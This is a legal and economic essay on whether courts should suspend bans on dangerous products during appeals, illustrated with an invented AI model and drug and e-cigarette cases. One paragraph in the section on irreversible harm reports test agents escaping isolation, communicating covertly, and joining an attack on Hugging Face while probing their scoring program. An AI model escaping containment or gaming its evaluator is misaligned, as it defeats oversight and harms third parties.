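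*Zuckerfabrik* (1991) sets a stricter test for cases that challenge the validity of EU law itself. German sugar producers claimed that a European regulation requiring them to pay a levy was invalid. The Court of Justice held that a national court can suspend a national measure based on a disputed EU law only if it has serious doubts about the law's validity, refers that question to the Court of Justice, and finds a risk of serious and irreparable damage to the applicant. Purely financial loss is generally not enough. The national court must also take account of the EU's interest in having its laws applied. Without these conditions, companies could get an EU law suspended in whichever country had the most lenient courts.

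A company would therefore usually do better to argue that the authority had misapplied the AI Act than that the act was invalid. If it challenges the act's validity, its request for interim relief must meet nearly the same conditions that the EU courts in Luxembourg apply, rather than just the national test.

EU law can also override national rules that suspend an order while it is being challenged. In Germany, an objection normally suspends an administrative order, and in the 1980s German wine growers filed objections to avoid having to distil surplus table wine under a European scheme. The Court of Justice ruled in 1990 that Germany should have ordered immediate enforcement. A German authority that let a dangerous AI system stay on sale throughout an appeal could face a similar complaint.

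### Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has blocked two well-known chatbots under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Privacy authorities can still order such blocks because the AI Office's exclusive powers cover only duties under the AI Act.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make for the block to end, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI published more information, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT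 returned on 28 April, while the Garante's investigation continued.

OpenAI negotiated instead of asking a court for a suspension, so no judge ruled on whether the block should apply in the meantime. Under Italian law, it could have challenged the order within 30 days, though filing would not have suspended it. The judge can suspend such an order for serious and specific reasons, and can do so without a hearing if there is an imminent danger of grave and irreparable damage. OpenAI's service was back within four weeks, perhaps sooner than a contested case would have allowed, but the company had to negotiate while it was offline, which gave the Garante a good deal of leverage. In the structured dialogue under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider can offer commitments before the Commission has restricted anything.

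The second block, of the DeepSeek chatbot, went differently. In late January 2025 the Garante asked two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. The Garante did not announce an end to the block during 2025, and no Italian court ruling on whether to suspend it became public.

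The order also left DeepSeek's main model available in Italy, and a suspension would not have changed that. DeepSeek had released the model with open weights, so people could still run copies on their own computers or use them through other companies. The Garante had blocked only the DeepSeek companies' handling of personal data.

### Urgent suspension in France

French law is more favourable to businesses than the EU test. Under article L. 521-1 of the code of administrative justice, a judge can suspend an official decision if the matter is urgent and there is serious doubt about its legality. The applicant must also have challenged the decision itself. A single judge normally hears the request, often within a few weeks.

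The French legal standard resembles the EU's, but urgency is much easier to show. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held in 2001 that suspending a decision can be urgent even if its effects are purely financial and money could later repair them. The harm must still be serious and immediate, and the judge weighs it against the public interest in keeping the decision in force. If a French authority banned the recruitment tool, its maker could rely on lost sales that would not establish urgency before the EU courts.

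Unlike the EU judge in *Moccia*, a French judge can also suspend a refusal and order the authority to reconsider the application. The applicant still has no licence, but it gets a new decision by a deadline instead of waiting for the case to end.

France has a faster procedure for serious and obviously unlawful interference with a fundamental freedom, in which the judge should rule within 48 hours. Civil-liberties groups used it in May 2024, when the government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, during riots. On 23 May, the judge refused to lift the block. The groups had not shown that it was causing immediate harm, since people could still use other social networks and news media. The government ended the block six days later.

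On 1 April 2025, ten months after TikTok came back online, the Conseil d'État ruled that the block had been unlawful. The court held that the government could cut off a social network in exceptional circumstances, but that it had blocked TikTok for an indefinite period without making the block depend on whether less drastic measures were possible.

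## Weighing a wrongful ban against a wrongful release

The judge who refused to lift the TikTok block left in force a measure that the Conseil d'État later found unlawful. The refusal may still have been reasonable, because the judge had to rule quickly and could not know how the main case would end. A fairer test is how likely a wrongful ban and a wrongful release each looked at the time, and how much damage each would have done. American lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether judges can make that comparison with arithmetic.

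### Leubsdorf's account and Posner's formula

In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that a judge ruling on interim relief should minimise the irreparable loss of legal rights that a hasty mistake would probably cause. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, rejects his method but quotes his main example. A poor man sues a welfare agency for an extra $20 a month. The money would be worth $32 a month to him because he could use it to buy food in bulk. The case will take five months, so the agency has $100 at stake and the man has $160. Neither could recover a loss later, because the man has no money and the agency is immune from paying arrears.

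Suppose the man has a 40% chance of winning. Refusing the payments would cost him $64 on average (40% of $160), while ordering them would cost the agency $60 (60% of $100). Leubsdorf concluded that the judge should order the payments, even though the man will probably lose his case. Mullenix objects that $20 buys only $20 worth of groceries, which would reduce the man's average loss to $40 (40% of $100) and favor the agency. Her economics is doubtful, since what matters is the food's value to the man who eats it, but the example shows that one assumption can change the result.

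Judge Richard Posner turned Leubsdorf's idea into a formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a dispute over the distribution of surgical staplers. He wrote that a judge must choose the course that will "minimize the costs of being mistaken", and should grant a preliminary injunction only if:

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

If Larch's developer asks a court to suspend the ban, the symbols have these meanings:

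- P is the probability that the developer will win the appeal because the ban is unlawful.
- Hp is the irreparable harm to the developer (the plaintiff) if the ban stays in force until then.
- 1 − P is the probability that the ban is lawful.
- Hd is the irreparable harm on the regulator's side (the defendant's) if the court suspends the ban.

The left side of Posner's formula is the expected harm from wrongly leaving the ban in force, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly suspending it. The regulator would lose little from a stay, so almost all of the harm from one (Hd) would fall on the public. Posner allowed for this by letting judges add harm to third parties to either side. He presented the formula as a summary of the usual factors, not a new legal test. Eric Brooks (2023) criticises the formula but describes the underlying approach as close to a consensus among academics.

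### An invented example

In this invented example, Larch earns more than in the earlier ones, so the ban costs its developer $200 million over the nine-month appeal. There is a 40% chance that the ban is unlawful. If Larch is available during the appeal, there is a 0.5% chance that someone uses it to cause $50 billion of damage, for instance by attacking a power grid. The expected loss from that risk is $250 million.

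The expected loss from a wrongful ban is $80 million (a 40% chance that the developer wins the appeal, times $200 million), and the expected loss from a wrongful release is $150 million (a 60% chance that it loses, times $250 million), so the ban remains in force during the appeal. The developer would need about a 56% chance of winning for the comparison to favor lifting the ban.

If the court could restrict Larch to vetted customers, and this cut the public risk by 80%, the average loss would fall to $50 million and the public's side of the comparison to $30 million. The developer's side, at $80 million, would then be larger, so limited access would be better than a full ban. This assumes that limited access would save the developer all of its $200 million. If vetted customers supplied only part of the revenue, limited access would still be better as long as it saved the developer more than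 $75 million.

Judges therefore have to repeat the calculation for each form of relief they might order. In *Lawson Products v. Avnet*, also decided in 1986 and quoted by Mullenix, another panel of the same appeals court saw this as a weakness of the formula. The harms change with the type of relief, which makes the least harmful option hard to find. But a judge who compared only a full ban with a full release would have missed the best option in this example.

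### When the ban is unlawful and the model is dangerous

The formula has a serious flaw in cases like Larch's. It counts harm to the public in the 60% of cases where the ban turns out to be lawful, but treats that harm as zero in the other 40%. Larch could still be unsafe in those cases, because the regulator could lose simply for failing to give the developer a hearing.

If the chance of an attack is the same whoever wins the appeal, the judge should count the whole $250 million. The comparison is then $80 million against $250 million, which makes the case for keeping the ban much stronger. Limited access is still better, at $80 million against $50 million, but it now has to save the developer more than $125 million to be worthwhile.

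This correction can go too far, because some legal defects do suggest that a model is safe. Suppose a quarter of the developer's 40% chance of winning comes from the possibility that the court will find the regulator's tests worthless, and that Larch would then be harmless. The public would therefore face the risk in 90% of cases, and the second side would be 225.

A more fundamental problem is that the new sum includes the public's loss whoever wins, but the developer's loss only if the developer wins. Yet the developer and its customers lose as much from a lawful ban as from an unlawful one. Brooks argues that if judges weigh harms at all, they should give them full weight. The probability of winning would then no longer matter, and the comparison would become 200 against 250. He thinks most judges would find this unacceptable, and takes it as a reason to stop weighing harms.

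| Harm counted, in $ million | For suspending the ban | Against full release | Against limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's formula | 80 | 150 | 30 |
| Public harm whoever wins | 80 | 250 | 50 |
| Both harms whoever wins | 200 | 250 | 50 |

In *Preliminary Injunctions*, Leubsdorf (2007) defended the approach he shares with Posner against Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz's proposal to base interim relief on economic efficiency. He argued that judges should consider the merits and the injury to each party's rights. On that view, the developer's loss under a lawful ban does not count, because the developer had no right to the revenue. But a regulator acting unlawfully also has no right to keep Larch off the market, so the same view seems to justify ignoring the public's harm when the developer wins.

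That reasoning is fairly convincing if Congress never gave the regulator power to ban models, because Larch would then return after the ruling anyway and the public would face the same risk from December. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2022 when it suspended a federal rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. The government said the rule would save more than 6,500 lives. The Court found that the agency lacked the power to make the rule and replied, in a passage Brooks quotes, that "it is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs".

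The argument is much weaker if the regulator merely skipped a hearing. The regulator could still hold the hearing and then issue a lawful ban, so Congress has not decided that the public should bear the risk. A judge therefore has good reason to count harm to the public even if the developer is likely to win.

### Harm that a later shutdown cannot undo

The size of Hd depends on how much of the harm would remain if the court suspended the ban in March and upheld it in December. Upholding the ban would stop misuse of a hosted model through the developer's servers, but users would still have their copies of an open-weight model.

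When Italy blocked DeepSeek in 2025, anyone could still run the company's main model. The same problem arose in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai put comparable models "in anyone's hands" around the same time, though he accepts that this did not prove they were equal to Mythos. If one of those models later proved dangerous, a court could not recall the copies.

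A stay that allowed an open-weight release would therefore permanently decide much of the case. The judge should also count harm over a longer period than the appeal. If the 0.5% risk recurred every nine months for three years, the average loss would be about $1 billion instead of $250 million. The true figure could be lower, because defences improve and attackers move on to newer models.

The release of a hosted model is only partly reversible. A thief could copy Larch's weights from the developer's servers and keep running the model after a shutdown, as anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can. Users can also do lasting damage before the shutdown. Krikorian reports that by late May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 software flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws. Most of the 1,596 were not working methods of attack, but an attacker who had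 used a model to compile a similar list would still have it after losing access to the model.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also steal data themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. As Perez recounts, they found a way to exchange messages and escaped to the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents. An independent investigation concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that was scoring them. If they had taken customers' passwords or private files, switching the agents off would not have made that information secret again.

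The attack came from an internal test, so a ban on releasing the models would not have prevented it. The judge in Larch's case should likewise count only harm that the ban would prevent. If the developer's own staff kept running Larch as an agent during the appeal, some of the risk would remain under either ruling.

Physical injuries are permanent in a more obvious way, and some systems that cause them are hard to stop. In some of the AI incidents Perez studied, the system could in principle have been stopped but never was. Legal authority or an institution to use it was usually missing in cases of harm to information, finances or society, while the technical means to stop the system were usually missing in cases involving physical harm or agents. A judge who plans to restore the ban if something goes wrong should therefore ask whether the developer could carry out the order. Shutting down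 Larch's servers, for example, might not stop a program that Larch had already installed on a customer's machine.

### Harm that lifting a ban cannot undo

A wrongful ban can also do permanent damage. If Larch would be commercially current for only a year, a nine-month ban uses up most of that time, and the developer cannot recover those months by winning in December.

A shutdown can also harm people who protect computer systems. Krikorian reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found 271 bugs that the Firefox browser team then fixed in a single release. After the June order, more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless, arguing that it took tools away from defenders without removing the risk, since comparable abilities already existed elsewhere. Krikorian cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of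 ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models were equally capable.

If attackers could do 80% as much damage with comparable models, banning Larch would avert only a fifth of the expected harm, or $50 million. But the ban would also harm defenders less, because they could switch to those models too. The security leaders' argument is strongest if attackers can use foreign or illegal copies while hospitals and software companies cannot.

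How much a ban harms defenders also depends on whether they lack tools or staff. Krikorian himself writes that they are short of capacity to sort through reported flaws and patch them. Roughly 1,500 disclosed flaws were still unpatched, so many teams already had plenty of work without a model that found more. They would lose more from the ban if they also used the model to write patches.

Suppose losing Larch would expose defenders to an extra $100 million of damage. They would suffer it whether or not the ban was lawful, so it should count in full, just as damage from attacks does. The case for a stay then rises from $80 million to $180 million, much closer to the $250 million against it but still lower.

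The government banned Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its public release. Anthropic trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried officials, and made the model available worldwide again on 1 July. A 19-day gap does much less damage than a nine-month one, and this one gave the company time to fix the problem the government had identified.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop an area of wilderness when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Preserving the wilderness leaves the option of developing it later, while developing it destroys it permanently. If people will learn more about its value in the meantime, they have an extra reason to keep the choice open. The OECD calls this extra benefit quasi-option value, and notes that it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility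 and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose, in a second invented example, that there is a 10% chance that Larch can bring down a power grid. If it can, there is a 5% chance that someone uses it to do so within nine months, causing $50 billion in damage. The overall risk is again 0.5%. Nine months of access is worth $400 million to the developer and its customers together, and three months of tests would establish whether Larch has this ability.

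If the developer publishes Larch's weights immediately, the average gain is $150 million ($400 million minus $250 million). If it waits for the tests, it loses a third of the $400 million but has a 90% chance of being able to release a safe model for the remaining six months, so the average gain is $240 million. Waiting is better because it avoids an irreversible release in the 10% of cases where the tests go badly.

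The result is different if Larch is a hosted model, because the developer can release it immediately, run the tests at the same time, and switch it off after three months if necessary. The average benefit from access is about $373 million. The public bears the risk for only three months, at an average cost of $83 million, so the average net benefit is about $290 million.

| Average gain, in $ million | Release now | Wait three months for tests |
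|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 150 | 240 |
| Hosted | 290 | 240 |

These figures understate the harm from an open release because they leave out any harm from open weights after the ninth month. They also rest on the assumption that misuse is equally likely in every month. If attackers rushed to use Larch before a shutdown, the advantage of the hosted model could disappear.

Waiting helps only if it produces information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed knowledge would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. Laboratory tests of Larch fit that assumption, but some problems may appear only when millions of people use a model. If three months offline would produce no new information, the developer would publish the weights later with the same doubts, and the average gain would be $100 million, which is less than the gain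 from an immediate release. A regulator that wants to keep a ban in force because more evidence is coming should therefore be able to name the tests and say when they will finish.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Brooks proposes that judges compare how much each choice would make permanent, instead of how much harm it would do. The judge would multiply the developer's chance of winning by the share of the ban's effects that would become permanent before the final ruling. She would then multiply the regulator's chance of winning by the share of a stay's effects that would become permanent by then, and suspend the ban if the first figure is larger.

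His example is a prisoner on death row with a 40% chance of proving that the death penalty is unconstitutional. All the effects of an execution are permanent, but only about 5% of the effects of a year's delay are. Multiplying each share by the chance that the decision is wrong gives 40% for allowing the execution and 3% for delaying it, so the judge should delay it.

Suppose Larch has a commercial life of 18 months and would pose a risk for the same period. After a nine-month appeal, half the effects of either choice are permanent. If the developer has a 40% chance of winning, a wrongful ban gets a weight of 20% (40% of half) and a wrongful release 30% (60% of half). The ban remains in force simply because the developer is more likely to lose. If Larch has open weights, nearly all the effects of a stay are permanent, and the weight of a wrongful release rises to nearly 60%. But if a hosted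 Larch would be obsolete after nine months while the risk would still last 18, the appeal would take up its whole commercial life. A wrongful ban then gets a weight of 40% against 30% for a wrongful release, and the developer gets a stay.

Brooks's method treats a wrongful ban and a wrongful release as equally serious, on the theory that lawmakers already weighed the harms when they wrote the law. Judges therefore don't have to put a value on a catastrophe. That assumption would be reasonable under a statute on AI models, but it is much less reasonable when a regulator relies on an older export-control law whose drafters never considered AI models.

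### Unknown probabilities

All these calculations require numbers that no judge has. Luther Swygert, who dissented when the Seventh Circuit adopted the formula, asked how anyone would measure P or the harms, and predicted that lawyers would "dust off their calculators". Mullenix found that trial judges mostly did not do the calculation. In *MidCon*, a 1986 takeover dispute, the judge treated the harms to the two companies as roughly equal and called the plaintiff's chance of winning "a long shot". Mullenix concludes that the formula made ordinary judgement look scientific but changed little else.

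Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, quotes a related objection from the remedies scholar Douglas Laycock, who argues that no single number can represent each variable, even in theory, because each stands for a range of possible developments. Laycock thinks judges should compare the factors in words, distinguishing a strong case from a weak one and harm they can repair later from harm they cannot.

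But a judge can use the arithmetic without knowing the exact risk. In the first example, if public harm counts whichever side wins the appeal, the ban should remain in force when the chance of a $50 billion attack is above 0.16%, or about one in 625. The judge then only has to decide whether the risk is above that level. Sometimes she won't be able to. If credible experts' estimates range from 0.01% to 2%, the average loss is anywhere between $5 million and $1 billion, and she can't use the formula to decide whether to keep the ban.

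The experts' disagreement about risk affects the comparison more than the developer's chance of winning does. Doubling that chance from 40% to 80% would raise the developer's side of the comparison from $80 million to $160 million, while the experts' disagreement changes the other side by a factor of 200. The court should therefore spend more of its limited time on the evidence of risk than on predicting the appeal. Bray reaches a similar view because judges' early predictions are especially prone to error. He would use the merits mainly to turn away applicants who raise no serious legal question.

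### Speculative catastrophes

A regulator could abuse the formula by claiming an enormous harm. A 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion, which is more than most models would earn during an appeal. A regulator could use such a claim to keep almost any model off the market. The developer could reply that Larch has a 0.01% chance of preventing such a disaster, and the judge would have no way to choose between the two claims.

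The regulator should therefore have to explain how the harm would happen before the appeal ends and why the ban would prevent it, and support this with test results. The European judges in *Pfizer* similarly held that officials could act on uncertain science but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A test in which Larch broke into a realistic copy of a power company's network would justify a much higher estimate than a general argument that capable models are dangerous.

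Courts should not ignore every unlikely harm, however. A 0.5% risk is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, so it would not meet the *Winter* standard for a preliminary injunction. This is not a problem while the regulator is only opposing the developer's request. But if the regulator had to seek an injunction against Larch, a strict reading of *Winter* could prevent the judge from considering the risk that made the case important.

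### What judges can know

Judges ruling on interim relief rarely know much about machine learning and have little time to learn. Bray expects them to err by giving too much weight to first impressions, sticking to views they have already announced, and noticing harm to the parties more readily than harm to people who are not in court. In Larch's case, the developer's lawyers would describe its losses in detail, while the people an attack might harm would not know they were at risk.

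The main problem in the Fable 5 dispute was a lack of written evidence. Krikorian writes that, according to Anthropic, officials described the bypass only verbally, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to fix it. Even a judge with technical training could not have decided between the two accounts without more evidence.

Bray recommends that judges issue more orders with an end date and ask the parties to propose milestones for reviewing them. A judge could leave the ban on Larch in force for 60 days, have an independent laboratory repeat the regulator's tests, and then decide again. If the ban proved unjustified, the mistake would have cost the developer about $44 million instead of $200 million. With a hosted model, she could instead allow access for 60 days while the laboratory worked. With open weights, only the temporary ban would preserve her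 choice, because copies downloaded during 60 days of access could not be recalled.

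## What happened when drug and tobacco bans were appealed

The figures for Larch are invented, but drug and tobacco regulators have faced the same choice in practice. In several cases, later evidence gives a rough idea of how much harm or benefit came from keeping a product on sale during a challenge. The estimates are uncertain because nobody could observe what would have happened under the opposite decision.

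US law gives the government two ways to withdraw an approved drug. Normally, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must first offer the manufacturer a hearing, and sales continue until the agency's final decision. But a health secretary who finds an "imminent hazard to the public health" may suspend the approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. Under the statute, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the secretary cannot delegate that decision. The current regulation, eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, still provides for both routes.

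### Phenformin

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. About 385,000 Americans were taking it in 1977. It sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the people who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended withdrawing the drug from the market. The following April a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to suspend it. The FDA began the ordinary withdrawal procedure in May, with hearings due to start in October.

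FDA staff estimated that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month. The range was wide because manufacturers' reports, foreign research and the records of individual hospitals implied anything from 0.25 to 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year per 1,000 users. The staff expected the ordinary procedure to take another six to twelve months, in which 10 to 700 people could die. On 25 July Califano suspended the approvals, the first time a secretary had used that power.

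Califano allowed general sales to continue for 90 days so that patients could move to other treatments. After that, a limited scheme would supply the drug to the few people for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. The staff estimated that 12 to 180 people could have died during the 90 days if nobody had switched. But stopping a diabetes drug abruptly is also dangerous, and Califano had listed the risk to current patients among his criteria.

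Seven doctors and six patients asked a federal court to block the suspension. They argued that there could be no emergency because much of the data had long been available, and that new warning labels might reduce the danger. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), Judge Corcoran refused the injunction two days before general sales were due to end. He held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could finish, even if there was no crisis. The FDA had worked out the size of the risk only that spring, after re-examining the old data.

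Corcoran assumed that the staff's estimate was valid and did not try to decide which scientists were right, though he noted that the suspension might prove arbitrary if the plaintiffs later showed that the estimate had no basis. He had "the greatest concern" about patients losing their medicine, but he thought the possible deaths outweighed that loss.

The FDA permanently withdrew the approvals on 15 November 1978, according to its *List of Drug Products That Have Been Withdrawn or Removed* (1998). That was nearly 13 months after general sales ended, so the ordinary procedure took longer than the staff had predicted. A later review, *Metformin*, puts the risk from phenformin at 40 to 60 cases of lactic acidosis a year per 100,000 patients, near the bottom of the staff's range of 25 to 400. If half of those cases were fatal and all 385,000 patients had stayed on the drug, about 80 to 120 people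 would have died in those 13 months.

The suspension probably saved fewer lives than that. Doctors were already prescribing less phenformin, some patients stayed on it under the limited scheme, and the replacement treatments had risks of their own. But the danger was real. Enia, Garozzo and Zoccali (1997), in *Lactic acidosis induced by phenformin is still a public health problem*, reported that cases continued in Italy, while the North American literature since 1977 contained only sporadic cases, in patients who had obtained the drug abroad.

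The highest estimate of deaths was 15 times the lowest, but the gap mattered little to the result. Even at the lowest estimate of four deaths a month, about 50 people would have died before the final withdrawal, and most patients had other treatments available. A judge can therefore rule on a very uncertain risk if even the lowest credible estimate justifies the ban.

Margaret Heckler, a later health secretary, also used the phenformin decision as a benchmark when she considered whether to suspend the painkiller phenylbutazone. She compared its death rate with those of other medicines. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone-Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* gives her figures as about 20 deaths per million cases for penicillin, 10 to 30 per million patient-years for oral contraceptives, and 60 to 1,000 per million users for phenformin. She found that deaths from two blood disorders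 linked to phenylbutazone fell within the range Califano had treated as acceptable, and asked for new labels instead of suspending the drug. The benchmark was not very precise, since her figures for phenformin were only about half those in Califano's order.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. The FDA approved it in February 2011 through its accelerated pathway, which accepts promising early evidence on condition that the manufacturer runs a further trial. In the original trial of 463 women, 36.3% of those given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those given a placebo, according to *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*. The follow-up trial enrolled 1,708 women, according to *Current Approaches to Risk Assessment and Prevention of Preterm Birth*. The rates of early birth were almost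 identical, at 11% with Makena and 11.5% with a placebo, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena on 5 October 2020. The manufacturer, which Covis Pharma later acquired, requested a hearing on 14 October. The drug stayed on sale until the agency withdrew it and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023 (formal notice in FDA, 2023). *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) gives most of the dates for the steps taken during those 30 months.

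| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Company requests a hearing and submits its evidence | 2 months |
| FDA decides to grant the hearing | 8½ months |
| The two sides prepare, and dispute documents and procedure | 14 months |
| Hearing | 3 days |
| Report, written comments and final decision | 5½ months |

At the hearing, outside advisers voted 15–0 that the second trial had not confirmed any benefit to babies. They voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena prevented premature birth, and 14–1 against leaving it on sale while Covis ran another trial. Several stressed that nobody had proved the drug useless either. One, the statistician Susan Ellenberg, said they were "back to square zero". That doubt favored the company throughout the 30 months, because the law kept the drug on sale until the FDA finished.

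The delay with Makena probably caused far fewer deaths than a similar delay with phenformin would have. Fortune (2023) lists blood clots, depression and allergic reactions among Makena's side effects. One study had also linked its active ingredient to cancer in people exposed before birth, but the FDA's scientists considered this only a potential risk.

Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, spent nearly $700 million on Makena from 2018 to 2021, according to a government estimate reported in Axios' *Preterm birth drug saga reflects concerns with FDA's fast-track process* (2022). If monthly spending was constant, about $220 million of that came after the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug. The estimate came from the health department's inspector general, whose office (HHS OIG) analysed insurance claims for *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted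 FDA's Accelerated Approval*.

Makena's availability had also made it harder to test whether it worked. It was already standard care in the United States when researchers were recruiting for the second trial, so few American women would risk getting a placebo. Only 22% of the participants were American, and 61% came from Russia and Ukraine. Covis then argued that the trial had failed because its participants were at lower risk than the women in the first one. The FDA's scientists looked for a benefit in higher-risk groups and found none.

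Covis also argued that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on sale. One adviser agreed, because withdrawal might make women afraid to take part. But the patients' representative said that if the drug were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than accept random assignment. Her view fits what happened in the second trial.

Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA formally forced off the market, according to Fortune. Other manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs once the agency made its intentions clear. Congress revised the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, too late to affect Makena. In *Accelerated Removal*, AgencyIQ doubts that the revised procedure will be much faster, because it still gives companies many opportunities to contest a withdrawal.

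A court can resolve a challenge within months while the product stays on sale. In 1969 the FDA voluntarily held back an order against antibiotics made by Upjohn while an appeals court considered the company's challenge. According to the opinion on Justia, the court moved the case up to its December session on its own initiative and required the agency to give five days' notice if it changed its mind. The court upheld the order the following February, so Upjohn had kept selling for a few months despite an order that proved lawful. By comparison, the manufacturer of Makena waited more than ten months just to learn that it would get a hearing.

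### JUUL

In June 2022 the FDA refused to authorize Juul's e-cigarettes. The D.C. Circuit suspended the order a day later, and the FDA itself suspended it less than two weeks after that. The alleged danger was unusually vague. The FDA said that Juul's data on possible DNA damage and chemicals that might leak from its cartridges were incomplete and partly contradictory, but that it had no clinical evidence of an immediate hazard. Juul replied that the agency had overlooked about 6,000 pages of data.

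In June 2024 the FDA rescinded the refusal and resumed its review. It authorised the Juul device and its tobacco and menthol cartridges in July 2025, concluding that the benefit to adults who switched from cigarettes outweighed the risk to young people. If the refusal had stayed in force, Juul would have been off the American market for about three years before the agency authorised the same products. The company might not have survived that long. Even with the refusal suspended, it cut about a third of its staff in November 2022 and needed money from investors to avoid bankruptcy.

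The stay therefore looks right in hindsight, but the 2025 authorisation doesn't prove that the products deserved approval in 2022. The agency had refused them mostly because evidence was missing or inconsistent, and it then had three more years to examine the company's data. The risk to teenagers had also fallen. In the government's annual survey, about 2.5 million school students said they vaped in 2022 and 1.6 million in 2024, and most of those who vaped in 2024 preferred newer brands. Different officials also ran the agency by 2025.

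No court ruled on the refusal. A better argument for the stay rests on what the judges could have known in June 2022. Juul had been on sale for seven years, the agency did not allege an immediate hazard, and the company had a specific, checkable complaint about data. A short stay would have been reasonable on those facts even if the FDA had refused the products again in 2025.

### Other e-cigarette refusals

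Other e-cigarette companies had to argue mainly about flavours. From 2021 the FDA refused applications for more than a million flavoured products, usually because the company had not shown that they were better than tobacco-flavoured ones at helping adults stop smoking. The agency argued that sweet flavours would attract teenagers. Many companies replied that the FDA had told them long-term studies were probably unnecessary, then rejected their applications for lacking such studies.

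Courts disagreed about the argument within weeks. In October 2021 the Fifth Circuit suspended a refusal issued to Triton, a maker of flavoured liquids, because it thought the company would probably win. In November the Sixth Circuit declined to suspend a similar refusal issued to another company, Breeze Smoke, because it thought that company would probably lose. The Supreme Court also denied Breeze Smoke's request for a suspension.

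A different panel of Fifth Circuit judges ruled against Triton in July 2022, but the full court ruled for the company in January 2024 by ten votes to six. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the FDA had unfairly changed its requirements. It sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to consider whether the FDA's failure to read the companies' marketing plans had made any difference.

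The judges who granted the 2021 stay correctly predicted how their own court would rule, but not how the Supreme Court would rule nearly three and a half years after the stay. A different court granted Juul's stay, and Juul later got a favourable result, so anyone who looked only at that case would be too optimistic about how early stays turn out.

The harm done by Triton's stay is hard to estimate. Large numbers of unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes from China were entering the American market at the time, and one of those brands, Elf Bar, was the most popular among students by 2023. Removing Triton's liquids might have sent some customers to products that were no safer. The benefit of a ban depends on what people use instead, and regulators cannot assume that an order against one company will stop others from selling similar products.

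### Mifepristone

In the mifepristone case, the regulator was defending the drug. The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 for ending early pregnancies, and by 2023 more than five million American women had used it. The agency relaxed its rules in 2016, allowing use up to ten weeks of pregnancy instead of seven, and again in 2021, when it stopped requiring patients to collect the drug in person. Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion sued the FDA in Texas in November 2022, claiming that it had underestimated the risk of serious complications. The agency replied that such complications were rare.

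On 7 April 2023 Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk used section 705, which lets courts postpone an agency's action, to suspend an FDA approval that was more than 22 years old. He delayed his order for a week so that the government could appeal. On the same day, a judge in Washington state ordered the FDA not to reduce access to the drug in the 17 states and the District of Columbia that had sued there. The agency would have struggled to obey both orders.

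The Fifth Circuit left the original approval in force because the challenge to it had probably come too late, but it allowed the order to undo the 2016 and 2021 changes. Justice Samuel Alito suspended the whole order for a few days, and on 21 April the Supreme Court extended the suspension until the appeals ended. Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the 2016 and 2021 changes again in August, but its decision had no practical effect because the suspension still applied.

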